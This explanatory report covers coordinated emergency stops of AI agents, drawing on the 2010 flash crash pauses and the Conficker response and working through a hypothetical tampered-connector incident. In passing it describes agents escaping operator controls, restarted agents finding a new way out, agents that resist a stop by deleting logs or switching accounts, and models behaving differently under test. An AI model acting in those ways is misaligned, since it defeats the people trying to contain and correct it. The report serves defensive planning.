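At 2:45:28 p.m., CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, automatically paused the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. An article from the Institute for Financial Markets notes that the pause began exactly when the contract hit its lowest price of the day. The price then recovered.

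Shares had no matching pause, and Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had started to recover. In testimony, CME Group pointed to this difference and credited its pause with helping the recovery. CME was praising its own product, but the regulators, in their final report, also treated the pause as useful because it gave traders time to reconsider.

The few halts on the share exchanges were uneven. The New York Stock Exchange could put a falling share into a slower trading mode while other exchanges kept trading it automatically. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) examined whether such differences had made the disruption worse, for instance by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes SEC chairman Mary Schapiro as saying that the "disparate trading rules" had aggravated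 it.

The final report put more weight on pauses inside trading firms. Many firms' systems had their own rules for withdrawing from the market when prices moved too sharply. Withdrawing made sense for each firm, but when many did it at once, almost no buyers were left, and some shares of large companies sold for a penny.

So one partial stop apparently helped that afternoon, and many others did harm. CME's pause worked partly because share traders were watching the futures price, so halting futures influenced their decisions too. The connector is in a similar position because all 10,000 agents take their stock figures from it, which is another reason to involve its publisher.

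### What the later market rules changed

The regulators' main remedy was to make halts apply in every market. Under a rule approved in June 2010, exchanges had to pause a share in the S&P 500 across all US markets if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to City A.M.'s *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears*. CME Group, which already had its own pause, also called for common rules in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010), particularly for the "highly fragmented" share markets.

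The exchanges proposed a permanent replacement in April 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). It set a band of permitted prices for each share. If more than 15 seconds passed in which trading could not take place within the band, trading in that share would pause for five minutes. Compliance Week reported that every trading venue would have to honour the pause, including brokers that match trades themselves. A trader could no longer get round a halt by sending the order to another American exchange.

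A separate rule, in place since 1988, halts the whole market after a very large fall, but it did not trigger on 6 May. According to the SEC, the old thresholds were 10, 20 and 30%. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the new ones as 7, 13 and 20%, with a 15-minute halt unless the market closes for the day.

Universal rules did not make the halts reliable. On 24 August 2015, a wave of selling spread from Asia to North America, and prices again broke down. Pollackov, who worked at the fund manager Invesco PowerShares, blamed this partly on the failure of mechanisms meant to calm the market. He added that a year of rule changes had not resolved the differences between exchanges.

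AI agents would be much harder to cover. The SEC knows every American exchange and has legal power over all of them, but nobody has a list of the agents using a given connector. Price is a clear trigger that every exchange can measure, whereas 20 orders a minute might be a fault at the pump company and normal business at a large retailer. Stopping a trade before it goes through leaves little to clean up, unlike halting an agent after it has cancelled one contract but before it has signed another.

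The bearings agent also needs a longer pause. Five seconds helped in 2010 because traders used the time to reconsider. After five seconds, the agent would read the same false figures and resume ordering, so its pause has to last until someone repairs the connector.

Common standards might still make halts by different vendors more alike. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, would have NIST develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents, according to McEachran. But NIST does not enforce its standards, so the bill would not create a duty for AI like the one that requires every trading venue to honour a pause.

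### Is a partial stop better than none?

The effect of stopping only some agents depends mainly on whether each agent adds to the damage independently. In the connector emergency, each agent's orders do roughly the same harm whatever the other agents are doing. Suspending the accounts of the 4,200 agents that have no fallback prevents about 5 million orders an hour, so an authority should do that at once and then look for the remaining 5,800.

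A partial stop achieves much less when one remaining agent is enough to do the damage. Suppose ten agents are trying to steal a customer database, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Stopping four of them reduces it only to 74%. With 100 agents, stopping 42 would leave the chance above 99.99%. The defenders would do better to take the database offline or change its credentials, which works against every agent. If the agents share information, as OpenAI's did in July, the remaining agents may also learn from the stop and change their methods.

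Some partial stops are worse than doing nothing. A shutdown can disable the defenders and leave the attackers running. It can also stop only one side of an activity in which agents balance each other, as buyers and sellers do in a market. If an order stopped half the agents that buy electricity for a power grid but none of those that sell it, the grid's operator would have to find replacement buyers within minutes. In a balanced activity like this, the authority should stop both sides together or have people ready to take over from the agents it stops.

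Displacement can also make a useful stop harmful. If an agent moves from a vendor that monitors it closely to a model that nobody monitors, the authority loses its means of stopping the agent and its best source of information. If the fault is slow-moving, it may be better to leave the agent where it is for a few minutes, slow it down, and warn its owner first, but this would be unwise if the agent is making 20 irreversible payments a minute.

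## How would a joint stop be run and checked?

If vendors act one at a time, an agent can move from a vendor that has stopped it to one that hasn't. Vendors, cloud companies, suppliers and authorities would therefore have to agree on a joint procedure before an emergency. It would need roughly eight steps:

1. Detect the fault and recognise it as an emergency.
2. Share the evidence with the companies that can act on it.
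3. Choose the narrowest halt that is enough.
4. Find the party that controls it.
5. Apply the halts in the right order.
6. Confirm that the agents have stopped.
7. Preserve the records.
8. Resume.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, is the closest thing to official American guidance. It lists ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers incidents in which an agent breaks through its operator's controls without an instruction from the operator or an attacker. The connector emergency would probably not count, because no agent breaks through its operator's controls.

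### Recognising an emergency

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers also disagree about which warning signs matter. Detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders.

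The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 means warning signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. This scale would help with a case like the July attack. But the connector emergency might stay at level 0 even while the agents placed 12 million false orders an hour, because every agent would be doing what its owner asked.

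A joint procedure therefore also needs a trigger based on effects. If the pump company's agent normally places five orders a day, its supplier could set an alarm for 100 orders in a day, which the faulty agent would reach in five minutes. An alarm would justify phoning the customer, and also searching for a common cause if several suppliers had similar alarms.

The companies need to share very little to find that cause. If they share a fingerprint of the altered connector, a short code calculated from the file, each vendor and cloud company could search its own systems without showing a competitor its customers' data.

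### Choosing a halt and finding its owner

Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish the level at which someone intervenes from the "intervention owner", the party with technical control at that level, who may not be the developer. Every level offers narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blocking an address or restricting access may be enough against a criminal using a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader halts and much more coordination.

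In the connector emergency, the narrowest halt is for suppliers to hold the orders. The agents can continue their other work, and the suppliers can reverse the hold in minutes. But it is enough only if nearly every supplier takes part, so responders would also need the model vendors, the cloud companies and the connector's publisher.

Whoever runs a joint stop would need a contact at each company who has the authority to act. If the stop depends on ten companies and each contact has a 5% chance of being out of date, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is out of date. Somebody should call the numbers regularly to check them.

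### What to stop first

Responders should usually block the harmful step first, then save the evidence, then stop the agent. For example, copying an agent's logs and working memory might take 20 minutes, and an agent placing 20 orders a minute would place 400 more in that time. If the supplier is already holding the agent's orders, none of them will go through during the copying.

Cutting the power first would stop the program at once but erase the server's working memory, which may contain the only record of the agent's current plan and the keys it was using. A cloud company can often isolate the agent without losing that memory by cutting the machine's network connection and leaving it switched on.

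NIST, NSA and CISA also list evidence collection as the step just before shutdown, but responders shouldn't read that order as advice to wait while people get hurt. If an agent is diverting a city's water supply and nobody can block the valves, stopping it is worth losing some logs.

The usual order is also wrong for an agent that may resist, because a blocked payment would warn it, and it might then delete its logs or switch to an account that nobody has found. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The companies should therefore prepare quietly and then cut every known route at the same agreed minute.

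### Who can already call whom

Some rival vendors are already in contact. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have had an agreement since 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In August 2026, more than a hundred technology companies signed an open letter urging the public and private sectors to defend themselves together against AI-related cyber threats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026). The letter shows some willingness to cooperate, but it doesn't oblige anyone to suspend a customer at short notice.

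In the US government, CISA is the obvious agency to connect these companies. On 3 December it issued guidance calling for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). But the White House left CISA out of its AI task force, and experts said the group could therefore struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CNAS found similar gaps in the government's AI Action Plan, which does not specify who has the authority to do what.

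The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly the same, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects either side to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what would happen after a warning. Without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

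A channel between governments also doesn't reach a vendor directly. If some of the 2,500 foreign-hosted agents ran on Chinese models, American officials would have to send the list of accounts to Beijing and hope that officials there passed it on to the vendor.

Other international bodies could help with particular emergencies. Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to shocks caused by AI. Unlike a new treaty, this would not require states to reach agreement during the crisis.

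Somani and colleagues recommend that developers regularly practise their escalation procedures. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior US national security officials and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. These exercises rehearse the discussion among officials, but a joint stop would also need a rehearsal in which two vendors and a cloud company receive the same list of accounts and try to suspend them.

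### How competitors contained Conficker

Competing companies have carried out something like a joint stop before, without a law or order requiring it. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008. Each day, early versions generated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to take control.

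Researchers worked out how Conficker generated its domain names, so they could predict them. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, ICANN and the domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block every name before the worm's author could use it. ICANN waived its fees. When the group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had secured all the names for the next ten days.

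The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, across more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to enlist the national registries. Ritchie (2009), of Canada's registry, recalled that the registries had no established contact route and no mechanism or policy for blocking names.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the group blocked all the domain names on 1 April. Its only known failures were on 10 and 17 March, when members missed two names and more machines received the new version. A week after 1 April, the worm's author bypassed the blocks through a feature that let infected computers pass updates directly to one another.

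The group depended on several parties that it could not compel:

- **National registries.** Most cooperated, but some wanted a court order and a few thought that registering the names would break local law. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, points out that when the list changes daily, even one day spent on a court order can hinder the response. Some registries later stopped blocking names for the newer version.
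- **Owners of infected computers.** The group could cut the machines off from their author but couldn't make anyone clean them. About seven million were still infected in October 2009.
- **Governments.** Police agencies joined the mailing lists but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally.

China cooperated more readily than the group expected. Its authorities agreed to block the domain names soon after a local holiday, though they kept their own data and sharing it caused conflict. This is mildly encouraging for the new US–China channel, but information about a leading AI model would be much more sensitive than a list of domain names.

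Members thought their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. The Rendon Group based its account on interviews with 15 members, who then reviewed the draft, so the favourable verdict is largely their own. Also, nobody knows what the author intended to do with the machines. In *Conficker Sinkhole*, Zeigast judged the effort against the later version more harshly, counting anything short of complete blocking as failure. That standard seems too strict, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. A single missed name would have reached about 1% of the machines that day, though those machines might then have passed an update to others.

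The review recommended hiring two or three staff to manage the volunteers, setting up a formal decision process and keeping clear records from the start. It also advised storing shared data at a trusted neutral site, as the group had done at Georgia Tech, with agreed rules for its use. By late March the mailing list had grown to at least 300 people, too many to make major decisions, and some members feared that the author was reading it.

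Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, found that some contact details were wrong and others led to people without the authority to act. He concluded that voluntary cooperation also needs formal arrangements. ICANN and the registries have since created a process that lets a registry quickly get a contractual waiver during a security threat. AI vendors and cloud companies could write a similar waiver into their contracts, so that a company could suspend a faulty agent without first asking its lawyers.

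A stop can fail if nobody pays to keep it going. In an earlier case, the security company FireEye registered the domain names used by another botnet, Srizbi, but ran short of money after about two weeks, and the botnet's operators regained control. AI vendors might give up sooner because they lose revenue when they suspend customers.

### The connector emergency as a timed exercise

All the delays in the following timetable are assumptions. Two other assumptions are that suppliers hold half of the orders and that 80% of the remaining agents install a clean connector automatically. The fallback and cloud shares are the same as before.

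| Time | Event | Assumed delay | Agents still ordering | Orders accepted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The connector starts reporting empty shelves | None | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 0:30 | A supplier's clerk reaches the pump company | 30 minutes | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 1:00 | The pump company traces the false figures to the connector | 30 minutes | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 1:30 | A coordinator matches this with other reports | 30 minutes | 10,000 | 200,000 |
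| 1:45 | Suppliers that receive half the orders hold them | 15 minutes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2:15 | The two US vendors suspend the affected accounts | 30 minutes | 5,800 | 58,000 |
| 3:15 | US cloud companies shut down more agent programs | 60 minutes | 3,650 | 36,500 |
| 4:00 | The publisher sends out a clean connector | 45 minutes | 730 | 7,300 |
| About 13:00 | Twenty callers reach the last deployer | About 9 hours | 0 | 0 |

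Suppliers accept about 31 million false orders in all, 21 million of them in the first hour and 45 minutes. Matching the reports half an hour sooner, and starting every later step that much earlier, would prevent 6 million orders. Halving the time the cloud companies take would prevent only about 600,000. The timetable depends on a coordinator who receives reports from both suppliers and vendors, and finding one may be the hardest part.

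The order of the steps also matters, though less than the early delay. If the coordinator had waited for the vendors to finish before asking suppliers to hold orders, another 1.7 million would have gone through. Asking vendors and suppliers at the same time would have saved about 600,000 compared with the timetable.

### Have the agents stopped, or just gone quiet?

An agent that has stopped ordering may have shut down, or it may be waiting to retry, moving to another supplier or checking stock only occasionally. A vendor can confirm only that the agent has lost access to one model.

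How long responders need to watch an agent depends on how often it normally acts. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an agent is still running. If it had been placing 20 orders a minute, a few minutes without an order would make them almost certain it had stopped. If it normally checks stock once every six hours, it would show no activity in five hours out of six even while running. One hour without activity would lower the 10% only to about 8.5%, so they would have to watch for the full six hours.

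Refused requests are better evidence than silence for checking whether a stop has worked. The Conficker group pointed the domain names it had registered at its own servers, called sinkholes, and identified infected machines when they connected. Similarly, a supplier could suspend an agent's account instead of deleting it, and keep logging the orders it refuses. Each refused order would show that something is still running and still has the old login.

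Responders can also set a decoy. The pump company could add an invented part to its database with a stock of zero and see whether anything tries to buy it. This should work on the bearings agent, but a more capable agent might recognise the test, since Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently during tests. For an agent like that, the cloud company should check from outside the machine whether the program is running and where it is sending data.

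When there are thousands of agents, responders could start by checking a random sample. Suppose the vendors tried to stop 4,200 agents, and responders check 300 of them and find none running. If 1% of the 4,200, or 42 agents, were still running, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So fewer than 42 are probably still running, though 42 agents could place 50,000 orders an hour.

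Checking a sample of agents isn't enough if one surviving agent could cause a disaster. The Conficker group sent 110 registries a monthly list of domain names for the next several months, and an automated system confirmed that every name was blocked before the worm was due to use it, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Any name that failed the check triggered an alert. A joint stop could use the same method, with one list of agents and a separate confirmation that each had stopped.

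### Keeping the records

The responders need two sets of records. One covers the agents, including their instructions, tool requests, model versions, credentials and the altered connector itself. The other covers the response and shows who asked for each halt, on what evidence, when it took effect and who checked it. The Conficker group had no formal log of its actions, and Piscitello found it difficult to reconstruct them a year later.

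The exact times in the log would also help settle who pays for orders accepted after a cancellation. Each company should save copies of its files before it repairs anything and give the copies' digital fingerprints (hashes) to a neutral party, so that the others would notice if anyone altered the copies later.

### Who decides that the agents can restart?

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before resuming. OpenAI's experience in July is a good argument for this, since its agents found a new way out within about a day of restarting. For the connector emergency, the evidence might look like this:

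| What responders need to know | Evidence | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The connector is clean | Its fingerprint matches the repaired version, which the publisher has signed with a new key | The publisher and an outside security firm |
| The stock figures are right | They match a physical count of several shelves | The deployer |
| The attacker has no access left | A search finds no unexplained accounts, keys or sub-agents | The deployer and its cloud company |
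| The agent orders normally | A person has approved its orders during a trial period | The deployer and its supplier |

The vendor and the deployer both lose money while an agent is idle, so neither should certify the restart alone. If an authority ordered the stop, it should lift the order for each account once it has this evidence, so that the pump company doesn't have to wait for 9,999 other companies to finish their checks. There should also be a quick way to correct mistakes. The Conficker group sometimes took down legitimate websites, but it restored them promptly and the errors caused little lasting trouble.

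A staged restart limits the damage if the repair has failed. If all 6,350 agents that the vendors and cloud companies stopped were restarted at once with the fault still present, they would place 7.6 million orders an hour. Restarting 60 of them, each limited to five orders an hour, would allow at most 300 orders an hour.

### What has to keep running

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, writes that disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. For a deployer, resilience means deciding in advance which work can't wait and how people would do it without the agent.

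Suppose a hospital uses the same connector to order medicines. It can't stop buying for 13 hours, and it can't trust its stock figures. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to count each medicine, checking all 200 essential ones would take nearly seven hours, but checking the 30 most urgent would take one hour. The hospital could then order those by phone. Its suppliers would need a list of customers whose confirmed orders they should release from the hold, and the hospital would need enough staff who remember how to order without the agent.
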